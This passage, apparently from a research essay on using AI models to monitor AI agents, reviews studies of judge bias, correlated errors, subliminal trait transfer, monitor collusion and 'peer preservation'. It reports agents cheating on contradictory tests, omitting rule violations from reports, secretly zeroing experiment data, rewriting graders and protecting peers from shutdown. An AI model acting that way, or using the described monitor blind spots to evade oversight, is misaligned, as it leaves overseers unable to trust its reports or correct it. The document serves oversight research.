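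*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two was right, its own was right about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

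That 86% may still overstate the bias, because a model that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to judge other solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to choose again. By their measure, Qwen2.5-72B had a 54% chance of voting for its own wrong maths answers and about a 34% chance of voting for the other model's, so only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference.

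Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. Only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The 2024 finding on summaries no longer held for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries. Some bias remained, mainly in larger models. Better quality explains part of the original effect, and uncertainty explains most of the rest.

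A monitor usually scores one record at a time, so self-preference is less of a concern than self-attribution bias. Self-preference would matter more if an operator asked a model to rank its own work against that of other agents.

### A new session, a disguise or another model

Starting a new session is the easiest way to separate the monitor from the work it reviews, and the baseline results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that this removes most of the self-attribution bias. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related effect. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after an error often led the models to correct it, so they were able to correct errors in their own output.

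Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a more modest benefit from reviewing work in a new session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that score and the new session's could be chance. This was a small study by one person, and even the reviewer in the new session missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

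Operators can also disguise which model did the work. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms. The preference came back when they removed most differences in style, perhaps because models also recognise their own way of answering a question. Self-preference may be a smaller problem than it first seemed. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this kind of test with their control, two of the three models showed no self-preference.

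Removing the agent's commentary may help more than disguising its style. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier model checks risky commands before they run and allows or blocks them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier did worse on real examples of overreach when it also saw the prose and the output of the agent's tools.

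The most direct evidence supports using a different model from the agent's. When Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and each other's patches, the inflated ratings came mostly from models rating their own. A different model costs more to run because it has to read the whole record from the start, and it can still make the same mistakes as the agent, for example because the two were trained similarly.

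### What the agent knows about itself

The case for having an agent monitor its own work is that nobody knows more about that work. A separate monitor has to infer from a list of commands what the agent may have written in its reasoning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants tempting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 59.3% of the 681 runs it examined where agents took the shortcuts, the agent's own text named the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid.

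Agents often don't report problems they notice in their tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model cheated in 65% to 86% of their attempts. These three models recognised the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time.

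At that rate, a clean report is only weak evidence of good conduct, though an admission is almost conclusive evidence of misconduct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain misconduct, agents admit it in 27% of those sessions, and innocent agents never confess. About 14 reports will contain an admission, and about 36 of the other 986 will omit misconduct that occurred. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of misconduct only from 5% to 3.7%.

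Agents also leave misconduct out of their reports on office work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models tasks that could be finished only by breaking a company rule, and the models' final reports often did not disclose the violation. In 89% of a sample of violations where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

Forgetting does not explain why agents misreport their own activity. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), researchers showed agents a true log of what they had done just before they reported. Among agents that had asked for permission after acting, this lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%. Late requests also predicted lying. In a new set of knowing violations, agents that asked late lied in 70% of cases, compared with 8% for the others.

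Specific questions can get more information from an agent than a general request for a summary. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated research project in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros. Gemini reported a successful run in its summary, but admitted what it had done when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any local changes. Several other models also interfered with the experiment, but most told the team without being asked.

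Developers can also train models to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. When questioned afterwards, the trained model identified its hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 and hardly any false confessions, while the untrained model always denied having one. The training did not stop the model from pursuing the objective. The objectives also came from the researchers' instructions, and a goal the model acquired by itself might be harder to uncover.

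It is also unclear how long models will keep disclosing their failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that this disclosure is unstable under reinforcement learning, the reward-based training developers use to make agents more capable. According to *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), self-reports and separate monitors catch different cases and work best together.

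An operator can ask the agent to report on its own behavior without letting it make the assessment, just as an officer can question a system's designers. The operator can treat any admission as a flag and give a denial little weight. The separate monitor should probably reach its own verdict before it sees the report, because a plausible explanation can make a judge more lenient.

### Planning the work

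In many systems, one model plans a task and assigns parts of it to other models. If the planner also monitors those models, it is checking work for which it set the objective and often the method, so it fails the legal test about as clearly as an agent that reviews its own patch.

Suppose a user asks for more disk space, and the planner tells another model to delete last year's backups, which it does. If the planner checks the result, it will find that its instruction was carried out correctly, because any misconduct was in the plan itself, which deleted backups the user never agreed to lose.

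Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with Claude Code. When the agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's classifier treats the agent's instruction as the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. A second check covers the subagent's actions before it returns its results.

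The comparison with officers is imperfect because a planner might judge the execution fairly and be unreliable only about the plan. Khullar and colleagues tested models on actions the models had produced, not on actions they had ordered, and the bias often vanished when another model had acted. The planner may also be the only model that has read the user's whole request. Under the law, officers are supposed to advise on projects at the planning stage. A monitor could similarly comment on a plan, as long as another model or a person wrote it and decides whether to adopt it.

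### Supplying the reward

During reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. If an operator lowered the reward whenever the monitor raised a flag, the monitor would help determine the monitored model's objective, because the reward defines what counts as success.

Training a model can compromise the AI that monitors it, because the model is adjusted towards whatever the monitor rewards, including the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor overlooks deleted logs, the model can learn that deleting logs is safe, and the same monitor will overlook it again after training. Officers also train staff, and the law doesn't treat that as a conflict, but employees can disagree with a training course and they know what it was meant to teach.

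A fall in flags may then mean that the model has stopped misbehaving, or that it has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor does not notice. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports that the monitor's score can look equally low in both cases. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors reading a model's reasoning mostly missed misconduct the model had learned from a flawed reward, and that a stronger monitor helped only a little.

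Banning all use of flags in training would stop a developer from correcting misconduct it had found. The developer could instead train on one monitor's flags and keep a second monitor's flags out of training entirely. The second monitor's flags would still be some evidence of how the model behaves, as long as the two monitors don't miss the same things.

### Blocking as well as reporting

When a monitor blocks an action, it makes a decision that a data protection officer could only advise on. Belgium's data protection authority objected when an officer decided a single deletion request. On a strict reading, a monitor fails the same independence test each time it blocks an action, which can be thousands of times a day.

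However, the law assumes that a manager is available to consider the officer's advice. With coding agents, that manager is often a user clicking "approve". Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product. Still, people asked to make every decision would often approve requests without really considering them.

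A monitor that can veto an agent's actions has less control than one that plans them, because it can stop an action but does not choose what the agent does instead. A conflict of interest arises if the operator later asks the same monitor to review the whole session, because it would be reviewing its own approvals. A separate monitor should do that review.

The power to block also creates pressure to raise the threshold for blocking, because each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. In an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier, according to the company's published figures, a quick first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real cases of overreach. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the first had stopped, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

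That may be a sensible tradeoff for a tool that interrupts people. A monitor that only reports could be stricter, since a false flag takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the agent from working. An operator could combine the two approaches by blocking only the actions that the second stage confirms and saving the other first-stage flags for later review. On those 10,000 actions, this would produce about 810 extra false flags, which are too many to read in full, but a reviewer could sample them.

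Auto mode also returns some decisions to a person. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. For the few actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

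## Do models with shared training miss the same things?

A separate model is less lenient towards an agent's work than the agent itself, but it may still overlook the same problems because the two models' training can overlap. Language models learn from much of the same public text, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose an operator runs two monitors that each miss 10% of misconduct, and reviews every record that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of misconduct (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same cases, both miss 10%, and the second monitor catches no additional misconduct.

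Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation $r$ between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. Two monitors that each miss a share $p$ of cases will both miss

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.6$, the sum is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. Out of 1,000 cases of misconduct, 64 get past both monitors instead of 10. The second monitor catches only 36 of the 100 cases the first missed, whereas an independent one would catch 90.

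The same formula applies to a monitor and an agent that takes every forbidden shortcut it misjudges as permitted, and no others. If each misjudges 10% of forbidden shortcuts, again with a correlation of 0.6, they both misjudge the same 6.4%, which is 64% of the ones the agent takes. The monitor catches only the other 36%.

This calculation covers only honest misjudgement. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule understands the rule, and in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks the models that cheated had mostly recognised the problem. A monitor with the same understanding could be well placed to catch such an agent, unless the monitor deliberately covers for it.

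### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

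The 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, and measures how often they got them wrong in the same way. It is not a value for $r$, and it doesn't mean that models miss the same cases 60% of the time. A monitor that either flags a record or doesn't can miss in only one way, so the relevant measure for monitors is how often they miss the same records.

Some of the similarity came from shared origins. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture by about 8. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

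Models from different developers can still give the same wrong answers. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An operator who bought one monitor from each company might have gained very little diversity.

### Measuring similarity

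Simple agreement overstates how similar good models are, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

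Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Models assign a probability to each answer option, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked according to its probabilities, averaged over all questions. The other quantity, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2) \cdot \operatorname{avg}\!\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

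where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities the two models assign to the correct answer and $n$ is the number of options in a question. The first term covers questions on which both are right, and the second covers questions on which they happen to pick the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models always put all their probability on one answer, each get 80% of four-option questions right, and agree on 85% of the questions. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. CAPA is then (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

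Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used CAPA to measure each model's similarity to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those higher marks were deserved, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

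One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, with 51% right against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Self-preference is therefore only part of the problem, since a judge can also be biased towards other models that make the same mistakes it does.

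The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the cause remains unclear. If the trend continues, operators will have fewer dissimilar models to choose from as agents become too capable for people to check.

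Differences between models also helped in training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, a stronger model learned from examples labelled by a weaker one. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, even though the weaker model's was only 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models had been less alike at the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A supervisor that makes different mistakes may provide information the student lacks, and the same could be true of a monitor. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

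### How much does a panel add?

An operator could try to dilute shared errors by running many monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. They judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$:

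$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For this panel, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, so even unanimous approval left a sizeable risk.

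Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But a separate task, in which judges chose the better of two responses, gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

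Majority voting is a poor rule for monitors because several that miss misconduct can outvote one that notices it. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. An operator could similarly benefit from the few cases where monitors differ by sending a record to a human whenever any monitor flags it. But this adds false flags. If 15 monitors each flag 1% of harmless records and their false flags are independent, together they flag 14%. To stay within a fixed limit on false flags, the operator would have to raise every monitor's threshold, and each monitor would then miss more misconduct.

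### When the judge wrote the training data

Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a new one. If the strong model or one of its relatives later judges the new model, it may reward habits that the examples taught. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of the smaller models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then acted as judges, comparing the trained models' responses in pairs.

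The leakage score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50% and its score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. The score for a pair of teachers is the average of their two students' scores. It was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't occur between every pair of models.

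The bias was smaller when the judge was more distantly related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The judge had supplied that model's own training data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but a different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, a judge's influence passed through an intermediate model with little loss. An operator who checks only whether the monitor directly trained the agent would miss this indirect link. The score also rose as a larger share of the student's training data came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

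The judges could not reliably identify their own student models' writing, so testing whether a monitor recognises the writing of related models would not reveal the bias. Part of the bias seems to come from style. After another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for the GPT–Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

It is less clear how much preference leakage would affect a monitor. The effect was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and stronger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good. A monitor's preferences have little influence when it checks whether an agent deleted a file, but more when it decides whether the deletion was a reasonable reading of the user's request. In the second case, a related agent's way of explaining itself might seem more reasonable than it should.

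### Traits in unrelated data

Training data can also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this subliminal learning. The researchers told a "teacher", a copy of the model GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained another copy, the "student", on 10,000 of the results. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered with the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

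Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misaligned much more broadly. They then had it produce number lists and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the student learned from the teacher's worked solutions to school maths problems. The researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked benign, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

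Traits passed reliably only between models that had started from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, also passed traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher changes slightly, one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, moves the student in the teacher's direction or at least not away from it. The theorem does not give the size of the effect after realistic training.

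A model that only read the numbers in its prompt did not pick up the preference, so a monitor should not pick up an agent's traits this way just by reading its logs. The risk arises if a developer trains the monitor on the agent's output, for example by fine-tuning the agent's own base model on thousands of past sessions.

Later work supports the basic finding but suggests it is less general. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) replicated the effect in a Qwen model. In one case, training on number lists raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the favourite politician from 0.06% to 78%. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. Some preferences moved the wrong way.

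In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to subliminal learning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments with open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually appeared only when training and testing used the same system prompt. A Qwen model trained to prefer wolves named them in about 50% of its answers with the matching prompt and 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. They could not check whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

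Other results suggest that the effect could extend beyond number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases of ordinary text strongly passed on two of five animal preferences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that natural language can carry a trait between different architectures. If so, using a different base model would offer less reassurance.

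A trait can even pass between models through scores alone, which matters if an operator uses a monitor to supply the reward in training. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented words or numbers that a student model wrote. The student never saw anything the judge wrote, but in 17 of 46 valid set-ups its preference shifted measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, and larger judges from the student's own family also seemed to reward different lists.

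None of these experiments tested whether a monitor that inherits a trait also overlooks that trait in others. This seems plausible for some traits. For example, a monitor that has picked up an agent's readiness to edit tests may see nothing wrong with an edited test. But a model can have a bad habit and still correctly describe it as bad in another agent's work.

### What counts as a different monitor?

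The simplest policy is to take the monitor from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true or false. With one type of probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity), pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

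The gain is small because the joint error rate also depends on how good each model is. For monitors that miss different shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose an operator's first monitor misses 10% of misconduct. A second monitor from the same family also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the first's, so together they miss 4.2%. A monitor from another family has a correlation of only 0.26 with the first but misses 15%. Pairing it with the first monitor leaves 4.3% undetected, because its lower accuracy roughly offsets the benefit of its greater independence.

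Reading the same model in a different way has a similar limitation. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' written verdicts with probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the drop came from better accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, which gave them an advantage over the written verdicts. Probes can still be worth using, but an operator shouldn't count one as an independent second opinion.

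A monitor's independence depends on where its training data came from as well as on its model family. Preference leakage occurred between models from different developers when one had written training data for the other. To rule this out, an operator would need to know the monitor's base model, which models wrote or scored its training data, and the same facts about the agent. Developers rarely publish all of this. A developer that monitors its own agents has these records, but it is also likely to have trained the monitor and the agents on the same data.

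A check that isn't a language model differs more from the monitored model than another language model would. When o3 rewrote its grader's scoring function, a short program that compared the grader's files before and after the session would have detected the change. Such a program doesn't evaluate excuses, so it can't misjudge them as a language model might. However, it would miss any cheating that didn't change those files, and it would also flag legitimate edits. A language model could review the flags, but if the operator let it close them without human review, the model's blind spots would affect the check again.

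### Evidence from monitors themselves

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, short claims and quality ratings. Monitors' errors could be more correlated when they check for misconduct, for instance if developers' safety training leads many models to classify the same behavior as acceptable. The errors could also be less correlated, because an agent's session contains many separate clues and two monitors may detect different ones.

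*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 open models from nine lineages as monitors on a code-review task. The better a monitor was, the more it tended to agree with the others. Combining monitors from different lineages was not measurably better than combining equally good ones from the same lineage, and no panel clearly beat the best single monitor. Weak monitors often looked diverse because each was wrong in its own way, so an operator who picked monitors for their disagreement could end up with bad ones.

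These results cover one kind of task and models much smaller than the leading ones, and the study could not rule out a small benefit from mixing lineages. Earlier work by Koran and colleagues, which Jha builds on, was more favourable to panels. Most of the varied panels of five monitors, all built on one small model, did better than a single call to a larger model at about the same cost. So panels may be a good way to get more from cheap monitors, but not a substitute for a better one.

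An operator can test its own monitors on a hidden set of labelled misconduct and count the cases both miss, rather than rely on averages from other people's models. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so a particular pair may be far better or worse than its model families suggest. If one monitor misses 40 of 400 cases, another misses 60 and both miss 22, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.37. Independent errors would have produced about 6 joint misses. The second monitor catches 18 of the 40 cases the first one misses, which may or may not be worth its cost.

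Another language model should not supply the labels for this test. If it did, any misconduct that all three models missed would be labeled harmless, and the monitors would look more reliable than they are.

An operator without labels can find some shared errors by asking each monitor about a statement and its opposite in separate sessions. A monitor that accepts both "the user authorised this deletion" and "the user did not authorise this deletion" must be wrong about one of them, and if two monitors both accept the two statements, they share an error. In three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check cannot expose cases where both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one, because each monitor's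 answers are then consistent.

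## Could a monitor cover for the model it watches?

A monitor could recognise an agent's misconduct and let it through anyway. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) calls this collusion, and its definition doesn't require the two models to have communicated. This differs from a monitor that lets misconduct through because it shares the agent's blind spots and doesn't recognise the problem.

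A monitor may give a bad session a low suspicion score because it missed the misconduct or because it is covering for the agent, and the operator can't tell which from that score alone. Suppose an agent deletes the logs of a failed test and the monitor rates the session 10 out of 100 for suspicion. If the monitor mistook the deletion for routine tidying, it will probably give any other model's session the same score. If it is covering for the agent, its score may change when the same deletion is attributed to another model. The difference matters because a more capable monitor may miss less misconduct, but it could also be better at hiding collusion.

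### Agreement without a message

Copies of one model may not need to communicate to conspire, as people usually do, because they tend to reach the same conclusion when they face the same question. Suppose an agent decides that a rule against copying customer data is pointless and breaks it to finish a job. Its monitor, a copy of the same model, sees the breach in the record, weighs the same considerations and decides that it isn't worth reporting. Neither model has signalled to the other, and the agent may not have expected help.

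An agent that expects a copy of itself to review its work can ask what it would do as the reviewer. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that agents built on the same base model are more likely to converge on a Schelling point, an option that several parties choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

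Two copies of a model with goals of its own could cover for each other without making a deal. In a simple example, they take turns as agent and monitor. The agent gains 3 points from misconduct if the monitor passes it and loses 3 if the monitor flags it. The monitor earns 1 point for a correct flag. A monitor that treats the agent as a stranger does better by flagging. But a monitor that assumes its copy will make the same choice when they swap roles does better by passing. Always passing earns 3 points as agent and none as monitor, an average of 1.5, while always flagging loses 3 as agent and earns 1 as monitor, an average of −1.

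The result depends on the model giving weight to what happens in other sessions and treating a copy's choice as tied to its own. It is unclear whether any current monitor does either.

### Drexler's argument and the replies

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that several superintelligent systems would not inevitably side with one another against humans, and he later restated his case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Many people in AI safety have assumed that they would. If so, adding monitors would achieve little, because the monitors would side with the agent they watch.

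Drexler notes that people and firms collude more easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and have a scheme that survives a defection. Designers of AI systems can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems with opposed goals, restricting what these systems can tell each other, giving each one a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and ensuring that one honest report is enough to spoil a scheme. Several of these choices make sense anyway, since varied critics also find more of the ordinary errors. To refute the claim that collusion is inevitable, Drexler needed to show only that one kind of arrangement prevents it.

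A typical monitoring set-up lacks several of the conditions that would make it hard for a monitor to cover for the agent it watches. When both come from one developer, there are only two parties, they closely resemble each other, and the monitor reads everything the agent writes. However, the monitor usually judges each record without any memory of the last, which makes covering harder.

Critics replied that if systems much smarter than people can all gain by cooperating, people should not expect to foresee and block every way of doing so. Such systems might predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return. People could not join in, because they could not predict the systems well enough. Drexler thought a general appeal to intelligence was not enough to dismiss a promising approach. Some of his supporters added that AI systems with unrelated goals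 would also be rivals, with no particular reason to prefer each other to humans. The critics answered that rivals can still strike a bargain when both would otherwise be switched off.

Other objections apply more directly to today's monitors. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably treat a copy of itself as it would an unrelated model. Language models are trained on much the same text, so it is hard to keep information about one model's circumstances from another. Drexler accepted that copies need special care, and that for some purposes designers should count several copies as one source of information.

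Adding monitors does not always make collusion harder. If a panel of five monitors decides by majority vote, three colluding monitors can let misconduct through, whereas all five would have to collude if a single flag were enough to send the record to a human.

An intermediate view is that collusion is avoidable in large, carefully designed groups but close to certain between two sufficiently capable systems left to themselves. Evidence could settle some of this, but there is little so far. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, still wants to fund work on general results about what makes collusion easier or harder, such as the number of agents and how similar they are.

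### Models that protect other models

The experiments closest to a test of monitor collusion are on "peer preservation", Potter and colleagues' 2026 term for a model's resistance to the shutdown of another model. According to a replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, Potter's team put eight models through six workplace scenarios. In one, a model had to score 20 pieces of another agent's work against a benchmark, knowing that the agent would be shut down if the score fell below a threshold. The researchers had made the work bad enough that an honest score would fail. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to switch off the shutdown mechanism or copy the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a safe server.

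The researchers also varied the two agents' history. A company file or stored memory described their past collaboration and summed it up in a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected the other agent more often when the history was good.

The replication tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history, and mostly confirmed the direction of the effect. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates. Those for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off, and the original team also got different results when they reran that model. With 50 runs, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction.

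The models seem to have known they were going against their instructions. Another AI model classified Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in the runs where Kimi protected its peer. In 99% of those runs, the classifier found that Kimi had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for its action. An AI classifier can make mistakes, but a figure that high makes it unlikely that Kimi failed to notice the conflict.

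When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, the four models tested protected the human about as much. They may simply be reluctant to give a verdict that harms somebody, and loyalty to other AIs is probably not the explanation. That would make the problem easier for operators to address, because they can hide the consequences of a flag from the monitor much more easily than they can remove a bias toward other AIs. It would also fit the finding by Gupta and colleagues that merely mentioning consequences can shift a judge's verdict.

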